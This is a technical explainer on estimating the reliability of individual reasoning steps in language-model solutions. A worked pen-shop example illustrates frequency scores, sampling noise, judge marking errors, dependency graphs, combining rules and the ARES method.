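Even a good replacement test measures only how much a step influences the answer, not whether the step is correct. Step 1 of the pen solution is correct but probably has little influence, because the question already gives the 12 pens. The invented display fee is wrong but may have no influence, if the continuations don't use it. Step 4 is wrong and changes the answer, but a correct step that fixed the calculation would change it by just as much in the other direction.

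### Why agreement can rise after an error

Agreement can be high even when most continuations are wrong. Four of the five continuations from step 4 end in 56 dollars, so agreement is 80%. The reference answer is 42, so at most one continuation is correct and the success rate is at most 20%. Without the reference answer, 80% agreement could mean a success rate of 80%, if the common answer is right, or at most 20%, if it is wrong.

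This happens because the model mostly continues from the claim it was given without correcting it. Once the prompt includes the claim that the shop will take 44 dollars a day, the natural next step is to subtract 36 and multiply by 7. The continuations agree because they all start from the same mistake and the steps that follow from it are correct.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this pattern snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues cite that work and give the example of a question about the current British head of state. If the model writes that the current year is 2021, it can go on to name Queen Elizabeth. Samples continued from the sentence about the year would tend to agree on her, since she was head of state in 2021, but they would all be wrong about the current one.

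They also point out that the last few tokens of a response are nearly certain given everything before them. Agreement between continuations therefore tends to rise towards the end of a solution, whether or not the solution is right. Agreement is always 100% at the final step because the text already contains the final answer.

Suppose we score each step of the pen solution by the share of continuations that end in the solution's own answer of 56 dollars. If steps 1 and 2 behave like step 3, the three correct steps get 0.2 each, while the two wrong ones get 0.8 and 1.0. The AUROC is 0, the worst possible value. A filter that removed low-scoring steps would delete all three correct steps and keep the error and the wrong step that results from it.

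A successful continuation doesn't show that the step was right, either, because a model can recover from a wrong step. The one continuation that reached 42 dollars may have redone the multiplication, or ignored the daily totals and counted the 2 extra pens, so its success is not evidence for the 44. On a multiple-choice question, it could also have been a lucky guess. The success rate from a wrong step thus measures how much damage the error does, which would be less for a model that habitually rechecks its work. Two models could give the same wrong step soft labels of 0.1 and 0.7, and both labels could correctly record how often each model's continuations succeeded.

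### An ambiguous score in a 2026 method

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning*, a June 2026 paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues, uses a frequency score as its signal of risk for each step. According to an appendix, the score is based on five "continuations conditioned on the original question and each step's subclaim" and follows Mohri and Hashimoto. But Mohri and Hashimoto sample from the question alone, then compare the claim with the samples.

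The description could therefore refer to support frequency, and the citation favors that reading. It could also be literal, meaning that the step was already in the prompt when the model generated the samples. The appendix doesn't specify what was counted in that case. If the score is the share of samples that agree with the step, it measures the model's tendency to agree with a claim that is already in the prompt.

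The main text points in yet another direction. It defines a step's uncertainty as the likelihood that the step is wrong "given its supporting ancestors". Regeneration frequency fits that definition best, since it supplies the ancestors and leaves out the step itself. The pen solution might get these scores under the three readings:

| What the model sees before it writes | Step 2 (correct) | Step 4 (first error) | Step 5 (follows from the error) |
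|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The question and the step | Close to 1 | About 0.8 | Close to 1 |
| The step's premises, but not the step | Close to 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |

If the samples start from the step itself, all three scores are high and there is little left to tell right from wrong.

The first reading seems the most likely, because the authors say they follow an existing method and "conditioned on" could loosely describe the comparison prompt, but the wording doesn't settle it. The paper's statistical guarantee holds for any score, but if the score barely separates right steps from wrong ones, the method would have to discard more correct steps to meet the guarantee. Before reusing the score, it is worth checking in the released code whether the step is part of the sampling prompt.

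## Sampling noise, matching errors and cost

A frequency from five samples is a rough estimate, even when it is clear what the model samples and what the scorer counts. One of the five sampled answers supported step 4 of the pen solution. In another five from the same model, none or two could easily have supported it.

### How far off a count of five can be

Let $p$ be a step's true agreement, meaning the share of samples that would agree with it if the model produced an unlimited number at the same settings. If the samples are independent and the marking is perfect, the number that agree out of $n$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The observed share equals $p$ on average. Its standard error, the typical size of a miss, is

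$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a step with a true agreement rate of $p = 0.8$, a score based on $n = 5$ samples has a standard error of 0.18. All five samples agree with the step in 33% of draws, four agree in 41%, and three or fewer agree in 26%. A filter that keeps steps scoring at least 0.7 would therefore remove this step about a quarter of the time, even though its true agreement rate is above the cutoff. With 20 samples, the filter would remove it 9% of the time.

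The Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works reasonably well with small samples, gives the range of true agreement rates compatible with a given count. At the 95% level, this range is about 0.57 to 1 for five out of five. In the pen solution, it is 0.23 to 0.88 for step 2 (three out of five) and 0.04 to 0.62 for step 4 (one out of five). These two intervals overlap over most of their length, even though one step is right and the other is wrong.

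The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. At $p = 0.5$, a standard error of 0.05 requires 100 samples. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 9,604. They conclude that estimating a model's probabilities from frequencies is impractical, and they use frequencies only to rank answers.

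Ranking steps is easier. If two steps from different solutions have true agreement of 0.8 and 0.4, five samples for each put them in the right order 86% of the time, tie them 10% of the time and reverse them 4% of the time. If the second step's true agreement is 0.6 instead, the order is right only 64% of the time.

Some related measures are also wrong on average. Suppose two final answers are equally likely. One of them must get at least three of five samples, so the largest share averages 0.69 when the true value is 0.5. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that the usual estimate of entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, tends to be too low with a handful of samples, so it also errs towards overconfidence. The distance between the continuations of two neighboring steps tends to be overestimated. If both steps lead to the same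 even split between two answers, five continuations from each give an average distance of 0.25, although the true distance is zero. A support frequency avoids this bias because the step is fixed before the sampling starts.

### What ties do to a cutoff

Five samples allow only six possible scores, so cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.75 remove the same steps. Raising the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.85 also removes every step that scored 0.8. Suppose that of 100 steps, 55 score 1.0, 20 score 0.8, 10 score 0.6 and 15 score less. Someone who wants to remove the 20 most doubtful steps has to remove either 15 or 25.

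Su and colleagues had this problem with whole answers, whose bunched scores made it hard to set an efficient cutoff. They separated tied answers using two further measures: how much all the answers to the question vary, and how similar an answer is to the most common one. For step scores, Mohri and Hashimoto use GPT-4's confidence ratings and also add a little random noise, because their guarantee requires distinct scores. The noise breaks ties at random, so a right step tied with a wrong one ranks higher half the time.

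Coarse scores may still be good enough for some purposes. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five samples for each of 130 prompts from four GPT and Claude models. They argue that the most informative distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement. The entropy of the final answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the model. It did far better on prompts with formatting rules (0.96) than on GSM8K problems (0.68). But they didn't try larger samples, so the experiment doesn't show that five are enough. And if most steps of a long solution score 1.0, the scores don't help a user decide which of those steps to check first.

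### When the marking model gets it wrong

The binomial formula assumes perfect marking, but a language model usually does the marking. Let $h$ be the rate at which it recognises support that is there, and $f$ the rate at which it reports support that isn't. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = hp + f(1-p)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses the same kind of bias in models that judge whether answers are correct, using the example of a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If a marking model has those error rates, $h$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.3. A step with a true agreement of 0.2 then gets an expected score of 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, and one with a true agreement of 0.8 gets 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.36 while the sampling noise stays about the same, so telling the two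 steps apart equally well would take nearly three times as many samples.

If the two rates are the same for every step, the expected scores keep their order, and a cutoff chosen on labelled examples will allow for the shift. Varying rates can change that order. For example, a marking model might often miss support for an equation because the fresh answers write it in another form. Suppose $h$ falls to 0.5 for a correct step with a true agreement of 0.9. Its expected score is 0.48, while a wrong step with a true agreement of 0.4 and the usual rates gets 0.54. The wrong step ranks higher, and drawing more samples makes that ranking more certain.

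Running the same marking prompt again is unlikely to help much. Rubin-Toles and colleagues generate the fresh answers at temperature 1.0 but make every other call at temperature 0, so a repeated marking call should return nearly the same marks, including the mistakes.

One can instead estimate $h$ and $f$ from examples that people have labelled, and solve the formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{\text{score} - f}{h - f}$$

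This correction turns 0.42 back into 0.2. It works for averages over many steps but poorly for a single step. A step marked as supported by none of five samples would get a corrected agreement of −0.5, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that such corrections depend on the quality of the judge and on how researchers collect the labelled examples, and that using one set of examples for several models must be justified. Using one set for several kinds of steps probably needs justification too, since a model that matches sums reliably may be worse at matching algebra.

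### Steps that share their luck

Every step's support frequency comes from the same five answers, so an unusual set of answers affects many steps together. Suppose 60% of the model's answers to the pen problem work out the daily totals. About 9% of sets of five will contain at most one such answer. In those sets, steps 2 and 4 both lose support, even though the model is no less likely to generate answers that support them.

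This matters for anyone who averages scores over a solution. If each of $m$ step scores has standard error $\sigma$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the standard error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

For ten steps with $\sigma = 0.18$, this gives 0.06 if the errors are independent. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between errors, it gives 0.13, so averaging ten steps removes less noise than averaging two with independent errors.

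Shared sampling error does make it easier to compare steps within one solution, because some of it cancels. With the same correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two step scores is 0.18, down from 0.25 with independent errors. A single cutoff for many solutions doesn't get this benefit, because each solution has its own set of samples. Regeneration and continuation take new samples for every step, which makes the sampling errors independent but means they no longer cancel when steps are compared.

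### What more samples improve

Extra samples reduce the noise in a score, but they don't correct marking errors or a mistake that most samples share.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, from March 2026, shows how much extra samples help in practice. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. They generated ten samples per question, repeatedly drew subsets of two, five or eight, and measured how well each signal separated right final answers from wrong ones. One signal was agreement, the share of samples that gave the majority answer. Another was stated confidence, a number that the model reports with its answer, averaged over the samples in the majority. The last was the plain average of the two. The AUROCs were:

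| Signal and number of samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

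Agreement improved by about 0.06 between two and five samples and by 0.02 to 0.03 between five and eight, so its gains were shrinking but had not stopped. Outside mathematics, stated confidence hardly improved after five samples. Agreement trailed stated confidence in all three averages at equal numbers of samples. At eight samples, it was ahead on four of the 17 tasks, clearly so in law (0.668 against 0.594). It also led on the AIME competition problems (0.900 against 0.817), but there were only 60 problems.

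Two samples scored on both agreement and stated confidence did better than eight scored on either one alone. Del and colleagues attribute this to the two signals carrying different information, and they found that the signals were least correlated when samples were few. Stated confidence may also help by breaking ties, because agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1. Almost any mix of the two signals worked equally well, which fits this explanation, since even a small weight on confidence breaks a tie.

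On GSM8K, the agreement score of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose only from 0.570 with two samples to 0.597 with eight, while its stated confidence reached 0.777. Most of what agreement missed for that model was evidently not sampling noise. In a separate comparison on three subjects, agreement was a much weaker signal when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, even at the same total number of tokens. Results for step scores from GPT-4, which wrote short solutions, may therefore be too optimistic for newer reasoning models.

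The study scored only final answers, so its AUROCs don't carry over to steps. Fresh answers can skip a step but not the final answer, and marking a step takes more interpretation than comparing two numbers. The effects of sample size and ties do carry over, because a step score is also a share of $n$ samples. A confidence rating for each step would probably help too, but that needs a separate test.

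### What the scores cost

Support frequency is the cheapest of the three frequencies to refine, because each fresh answer adds a sample for every step. For a solution with ten steps of similar length, the model has to write roughly the following amounts:

| | Runs, at 5 samples per step | Text, in full solutions | Text at 20 samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support frequency | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Regeneration frequency | 50 | About 5 | About 20 |
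| Continuation frequency | 50 | About 25 | About 100 |

A continuation covers half the solution on average, so 50 continuations amount to about 25 full solutions. A regeneration attempt covers one step, so 50 attempts amount to only about five. But regeneration also needs a description and a list of premises for each step, and a comparison for each attempt. This brings the total to 120 short calls if the descriptions and premise lists are generated once per step. Support frequency needs only one marking call per fresh answer.

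Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that their whole method uses eight queries and at most 16,000 tokens per example, which costs less than 10 cents with GPT models and about one cent with Llama-3.1-70B. They may have combined or reused some calls, since the original answer, the split into claims, five fresh answers, five markings and a graph would take 13 separate calls. Processing their 50 calibration examples cost less than 5 dollars with GPT, and they considered the human labels for those examples a bigger obstacle than the money.

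These figures assume short solutions. Del and colleagues let their reasoning models write up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so five fresh answers could take 300,000 tokens before any marking.

Adaptive sampling reduces this computation by taking fewer samples when the answer seems likely to be right. *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to predict from one finished solution whether its answer is right, and samples more solutions only if the answer looks doubtful. Across five models and four multiple-choice benchmarks, this used 71.7% fewer tokens than always sampling ten solutions, and 36.6% fewer than a method that stops once the samples agree, with about the same accuracy. The network needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

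Other methods differ in when they decide how many samples to draw. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) draws two samples for every question and uses the rest of a fixed budget on questions where the two disagree. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) predicts the spread of answers from the model's internal representation of the question before any sampling, and uses that prediction to set the number of samples.

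These methods are all designed to get the final answer right and are less suited to scoring steps. A solution that the first network accepts gets no further samples, so its steps have no frequency score. If sampling stops after two samples agree, a step that both support scores 1.0, but the Wilson interval for two out of two is 0.34 to 1. Steps with perfect scores would then have the least evidence, and a mistake that both samples share would never trigger more sampling.

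## Dependency graphs and fixed rules for combining step scores

Step 5 of the pen solution gets a good regeneration score because 56 follows from 36 and 44. The step is still wrong, but to see this, a user has to know that it relies on step 4 and that step 4 scored badly. A dependency graph records this reliance, and a rule for combining scores can then lower step 5's score to account for step 4's.

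### How a model draws the graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues have a language model draw the graph. GPT-4o receives the question and the numbered claims, and returns an adjacency matrix, a square table of zeros and ones with one row and one column per claim. A 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ means that claim $j$ relies on claim $i$. For the pen solution, the matrix should be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

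The last row says that step 5 relies on steps 2 and 4.

The prompt contains two solved examples with commentary. It tells the model to include implicit reliance, and to give no ancestors to definitions or facts from the question. It also tells the model to ignore whether the claims are correct. In the second example, a claim factors $x^2 + 2x + 15$ as $(x+3)(x-5)$, which is wrong, and the next claims read the zeros off that result and add them. The model answer still links each claim to the one before it. (The commentary offers $(x-3)(x+5)$ as the right factoring, which is also wrong, since it multiplies out to $x^2 + 2x - 15$. This probably does little harm, because the graph only records what each claim uses.)

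Edges between wrong claims are useful because they show how an error spread. Without the edge from step 4 to step 5, a filter could remove the 44 dollars and keep the 56 dollars calculated from it. Among the graphs with at least one wrong claim, half had an edge between two wrong claims. On ten MATH problems, GPT-4o's graphs were more useful for filtering than graphs the researchers drew by hand. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra edges between wrong claims.

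The hand-made graphs follow a stricter concept, the ideal deducibility graph. It has an extra node for the question and accepted knowledge, and a path runs from that node to every claim that really follows from it. Such a graph would make scores unnecessary, since the wrong claims would be those that no path reaches, but drawing it requires knowing which claims are right.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore settle for what they call an approximate deducibility graph. Take any ancestor-closed set of steps, and call an order of those steps sound if each one follows from the question, accepted knowledge and the steps before it. The graph has to meet two conditions:

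- If the set has a sound order, then every order that puts ancestors before their descendants is sound.
- If the set has no sound order, then no larger set has one either.

If a step can be justified at all, its ancestors are enough to justify it, and adding more steps never repairs a bad set. The definition allows unnecessary edges as long as they don't create a cycle. Missing edges are more serious. If the pen graph lacked the edge from step 2 to step 5, a filter could keep step 5 without step 2, and the reader would see an unexplained subtraction of 36 dollars.

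### How good the graphs are

Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared the first ten graphs from each of two models with ideal graphs made by hand. GPT-4o's graphs were an average of 1.8 edits (such as adding or removing an edge) away from the ideal ones, and all ten met the approximate definition. Llama-3.1-70B's graphs were an average of 10.7 edits away, and four of the ten met the definition.

With only ten graphs per model, the Wilson intervals for the share that meet the definition are wide, from 0.72 to 1 for GPT-4o and from 0.17 to 0.69 for Llama. Llama also generated its graphs for solutions that it had written and split itself, so part of the gap may come from the solutions. Some edits may not correct errors, because when a claim follows from either of two earlier claims, an edge from either one gives an ideal graph.

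Even a plain chain, in which every step relies on the one before, meets the definition if the solution presents its steps in a workable order, because the chain's only error is to count extra steps as ancestors. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used a chain as a fallback when Llama returned a graph with a cycle. A perfect score on the definition therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o found the branches in a solution. The small edit distance is better evidence that it did, though they add that GPT-4o struggled with long solutions containing many claims.

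### When the graph is a plain chain

In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues found that 45 of 50 GSM8K solutions from Llama-3.1-8B had dependency graphs that were plain chains, with no branches and no links that skipped a step. In a chain, every earlier step is an ancestor of the current step and every later step is a descendant, so the graph adds no information beyond the order in which the model wrote the steps.

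In the pen solution, treating the steps as a chain lowers the score of a correct step. Step 3 (14 pens) doesn't rely on step 2 (36 dollars), which is also correct but has a support frequency of only 0.6 because some answers used the shortcut. With the real graph, the lowest score among step 3 and its ancestors is step 3's own 0.8. A chain makes step 2 an ancestor of step 3, which reduces the lowest score to 0.6.

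The true share of chains may be lower than 90%. The opening example in the same paper, also a GSM8K problem solved by Llama-3.1-8B, compares an electricity bill before and after someone adds a device. Its seventh step subtracts step 3's result from step 6's, which a chain can't represent. The prompt in the paper's appendix contains no solved examples, unlike the one for GPT-4o, so a small model may have missed some branches. Alternatively, the 50 problems may have been simple.

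Wang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on finding a complicated graph, because it corrected answers about as well on the 45 chains as on all 50 solutions (net gains of 16.7 and 15.3 percentage points). That may be right, but the two figures had to be close, because the 45 chains make up nine tenths of the 50 solutions.

Solutions to competition problems seem to branch more than solutions to short word problems. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's graphs with plain chains on MATH, their filter kept fewer claims in most settings. The chains did better on FELM, which includes word problems like those in GSM8K, so a graph may not be worth generating for short word problems.

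### Maximum, mean, sum and product

Let $r_i$ be the risk score of step $i$, and let $A$ be the set containing a step and all its ancestors. Four simple rules turn the scores in $A$ into one risk for the step:

$$\max_{i \in A} r_i \qquad\quad \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} r_i \qquad\quad \sum_{i \in A} r_i \qquad\quad 1 - \prod_{i \in A}(1 - r_i)$$

Taking the maximum risk is the same as taking the minimum frequency score, and the last formula is one minus the product of the frequency scores. The table applies these formulas to the pen solution, using the support frequencies from the five fresh answers. The final column gives descendant weighting, which uses the later steps instead of the earlier ones.

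| Step | Correct? | Own risk | Maximum | Mean | Sum | 1 − product | Descendant weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sells 12 pens a day now | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2. Takes 36 dollars a day now | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3. Will sell 14 pens a day | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4. Will take 44 dollars a day | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
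| 5. Weekly rise of 56 dollars | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

All the other steps are ancestors of step 5, so its row also gives the first four rules' scores for the whole solution. Every rule ranks the correct steps above the wrong ones in this example, but the rules behave differently as solutions get longer.

Averaging hides single errors. If step 5 had 15 more ancestors, all correct and with zero risk, its mean risk would fall from 0.44 to 0.11, below the 0.2 for step 2, which is correct, while its maximum would stay at 0.8. Xu and colleagues compare a line of reasoning to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. That argument favors the maximum, but their evidence comes from token-level signals and may not apply to frequency scores.

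The maximum rule is sensitive to sampling noise. Suppose ten steps each have a true agreement of 0.8, and the scorer draws five separate samples for each. There is a 45% chance that at least one step scores 0.4 or less, in which case the rule gives the whole solution a risk of at least 0.6. Longer solutions are more likely to have their score determined by sampling error in a single step.

If each $r_i$ is the true probability that step $i$ is wrong, the sum is the expected number of wrong steps. The probability that at least one step is wrong is at most this sum, however the steps depend on each other. But frequency scores are not error probabilities, and a correct step can have a high risk because most answers leave it out. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.05 each add up to 1.0, more than a single step with a risk of 0.8. If the small risks come from omissions and marking errors, the sum mostly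 penalises length.

### Why the product is not the chance that everything is right

Multiplying the five support frequencies gives

$$1.0 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.0192$$

It is tempting to read this as a 2% chance that the whole solution is right. Probability theory does have a product rule for this, but each factor must be conditional on the steps before it:

$$P(\text{all right}) = P(\text{1 right}) \times P(\text{2 right} \mid \text{1 right}) \times P(\text{3 right} \mid \text{1, 2 right}) \times \cdots$$

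Support frequencies aren't conditional on earlier steps. Step 5 scores 0.2 because only answer C ends in 56, a result of its error in step 4. The low score for step 5 therefore reflects the uncertainty about step 4, and multiplying the two scores counts that uncertainty twice.

The marks from the five answers show how large the mistake is. Answer C supports all five steps, so 20% of the answers agree with the whole solution, about ten times what the product suggests. Conditional shares give the right figure. All five answers support step 1, and three of those five support step 2. All three of these support step 3, one of the three supports step 4, and that one also supports step 5:

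$$\frac{5}{5} \times \frac{3}{5} \times \frac{3}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{1} = 0.2$$

Even this figure is only the share of answers that repeat the solution. The solution is wrong, so the chance that all five steps are right is zero.

Regeneration frequencies are better suited to multiplication, because the model regenerates each step with its premises already given. The product then estimates how often the model would write the same chain if it worked one step at a time. The product still measures agreement, and it is unreliable when samples are small. A step with a true agreement rate of 0.4 has an 8% chance of scoring zero out of five, which would make the whole product zero.

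### Letting later steps vote on earlier ones

The rules above pass doubt from a step to its descendants. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried the opposite direction. Their descendant weighting mixes a step's own risk with the median risk of its descendants:

$$r'_i = (1-\beta)\,r_i + \beta \cdot \text{median}\{r_j : j \text{ is a descendant of } i\}$$

They tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 because it performed well. Of the several similar rules they compared, the median version was the least sensitive to small changes in $\beta$, perhaps because outliers have little effect on a median.

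Step 2 of the pen solution has one descendant, step 5, so its new risk is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. Step 3's descendants, steps 4 and 5, both have a risk of 0.8, so its new risk is 0.5. The descendants of step 1 have risks of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, with a median of 0.6, so its new risk is 0.3. The formula doesn't cover step 5, which has no descendants, so step 5 keeps its original score of 0.8 in the table. An implementation that treated the missing median as zero would give step 5 a risk of 0.4 and rank it as safer than the correct step 2.

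Descendant weighting is most likely to help when a step's own score is low only because the fresh answers left the step out. In the bus problem, the step that states 5 + 9 = 14 may get little support for this reason. Suppose its own risk is 0.8 and the later steps that use the 14 have a median risk of 0.2. The rule lowers the step's risk to 0.5. This is reasonable because well-supported results that rely on a step are some evidence for it.

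It can also catch a marking mistake. If GPT-4 had wrongly found support for the 44 dollars in four of the five answers, step 4 would have a risk of only 0.2. Step 5's risk of 0.8 would then raise step 4's risk to 0.5.

The rule overstates the risk of a correct step when a later step fails for an unrelated reason. Step 2 is correct, and step 5 fails because of step 4, but the rule raises the risk of step 2 from 0.4 to 0.6. Weighting therefore narrows the range of cutoffs that separate correct steps from incorrect ones, from 0.4–0.8 to 0.6–0.8.

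Descendant weighting can let a late error in a long chain raise the risk scores of many earlier, correct steps. For example, suppose steps 7 to 10 of a ten-step chain are wrong, and each wrong step has a risk of 0.8 and each correct step 0.2. Steps 3 to 6 are each followed mostly by wrong steps, so descendant weighting raises their risk to 0.5. Step 2 rises to 0.35, and step 1 stays at 0.2.

Descendant weighting also fits support frequency better than regeneration frequency. Regeneration frequency takes a step's premises for granted, so it needs a combining rule that adds back the doubt about those premises. Suppose regeneration gives the pen steps risks of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, because only step 4 fails when redone from its premises. Averaging step 4 with its descendant, step 5, halves step 4's risk to 0.5 and leaves step 5 at 0. Taking the maximum over each step and its ancestors gives the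 correct risks of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.

### ARES: sampling which steps to trust

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more careful way to carry uncertainty from earlier steps to later ones. Its method, Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), evaluates each step using only the earlier steps it currently treats as sound. If an earlier step's soundness is uncertain, ARES includes that step in some runs and leaves it out of others.

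ARES needs an entailment model, which takes some premises and a claim and returns the probability that the claim follows. In the tests, You and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-4B to do this. One run works as follows:

1. Start with the facts given in the question as the trusted set. (If a fact is itself uncertain, include it with a chosen probability.)
2. Ask the entailment model how likely the next step is to follow from the trusted set, and record the answer $p$.
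3. Add the step to the trusted set with probability $p$. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat for each remaining step.

After $N$ runs, the score of step $k$ is the average of its recorded probabilities:

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_k^{(i)}$$

For the pen solution, suppose the entailment model gives steps 1 to 3 a probability of 1 and step 4 a probability of 0.1. Step 4 then enters the trusted set in about one run in ten. In those runs, step 5 follows from the trusted steps and gets 1. In the others, the trusted set lacks the 44-dollar figure needed to derive the 56, so step 5 gets 0. The final scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The doubt about step 4 lowers step 5's score only once and doesn't affect step 2's. ARES also needs no dependency graph, because the entailment model receives all the trusted steps and has to identify the relevant ones.

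ARES samples sets of premises, so its scores are not frequency scores in the same sense as the other methods' scores. The probability $p$ comes from a model's judgement. A regeneration frequency could probably replace $p$, but each run may use a different set of premises, and the model would have to regenerate the step for every new set.

The guarantee in the title concerns sampling noise. With

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

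runs, the scores of all $m$ steps lie within $\varepsilon$ of their true averages with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, this takes 265 runs. But the "true average" is what the same entailment model would give over unlimited runs. If the model believes that 14 × 3 is 44, more runs make the wrong score more precise. You and colleagues acknowledge that ARES can only improve on an entailment model that already judges entailment correctly.

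In tests, the method needed only 3% to 31% of the model calls given by the formula, because many runs produce the same trusted set and can reuse an earlier answer. Cutting the runs from 265 to 17 changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on any of the four test sets.

You and colleagues compared ARES with simpler uses of the same models. One asks whether each step follows from all earlier steps, right or wrong. Another shows the model the whole solution and has it judge every step together. The measure is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result for right and wrong steps. With GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

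| Test set | ARES | Each step given all earlier steps | Whole solution at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

The large gains come from ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, which the researchers built to contain inherited errors by removing a rule or an ingredient that later steps needed. In one ClaimTrees proof, step 7 uses a rule that doesn't exist, and step 8 applies a real rule to its result. Judging step 8 against all earlier steps gave it a score of 1. ARES scored steps 7 and 8 at 0 and the two correct steps before them at 0.79 and 0.82.

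On PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain more natural reasoning, ARES matched the best alternative or beat it only slightly. You et al. explain that inherited errors are rarer in these datasets and that annotators did not always mark them. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES was clearly ahead only on ClaimTrees. The method therefore works as designed, but its usefulness depends on how often real solutions carry an error forward and whether a user counts the steps that inherit it as wrong.

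Another test, on PRMBench, compared averaging the step scores with using only the last one. The task was to pick the correct solution over an altered version. Using only the final step's score, ARES picked correctly 66% of the time, and the simpler check of each step against all earlier steps did so 24% of the time. The second figure is below chance (50%), probably because the final step often passed in both versions and ties counted as failures. Using the mean over all steps, ARES picked correctly 73% of the time and the simpler check 79%. A mean can catch an error that the last step's score misses, because the faulty step's low score still pulls the mean down.

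### Graphs that record agreement

Some graphs link steps or claims from many samples, with edges that show agreement. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to long texts in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. They connect claims to the responses that support them and score each claim by its centrality, a measure of how well connected it is. The simplest centrality measure counts a claim's links. In the pen problem, step 4 links only to answer C, so its link count equals its support count of one out of five.

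More elaborate measures also consider how well connected the supporting answers are. This could give misleading results if the graph contains only the steps of the solution being tested. Answer C repeats the mistake, so it supports all five pen steps and has more links than any other answer. A measure that rewards well-connected supporters would therefore make step 4 look more reliable than it is.

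Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, build such a graph for reasoning. They sample ten solutions and draw each one as a path from the question to its final answer. A small model, Llama-3-8B, then looks for steps in different solutions that say the same thing. In the version that worked best overall, they merge matching steps into one node and give it a weight $w$ equal to the number of steps it combines. A path scores the product of its weights, and the confidence in an answer $a$ is its share of the total:

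$$\text{Conf}(a) = \frac{\sum_{\pi \text{ to } a}\ \prod_{v \in \pi} w(v)}{\sum_{\text{all } \pi}\ \prod_{v \in \pi} w(v)}$$

Dividing a node's weight by the number of samples gives roughly the support frequency of that step. But multiplying the weights favors long routes, because each shared step multiplies the score by more than 1. In the five pen answers, the route through both daily totals has weights of 5, 3, 4 and 2 and scores 120. The shortcut from the 12 pens to the extra 6 dollars a day is just as correct, but it has weights of 5 and 2 and scores 10.

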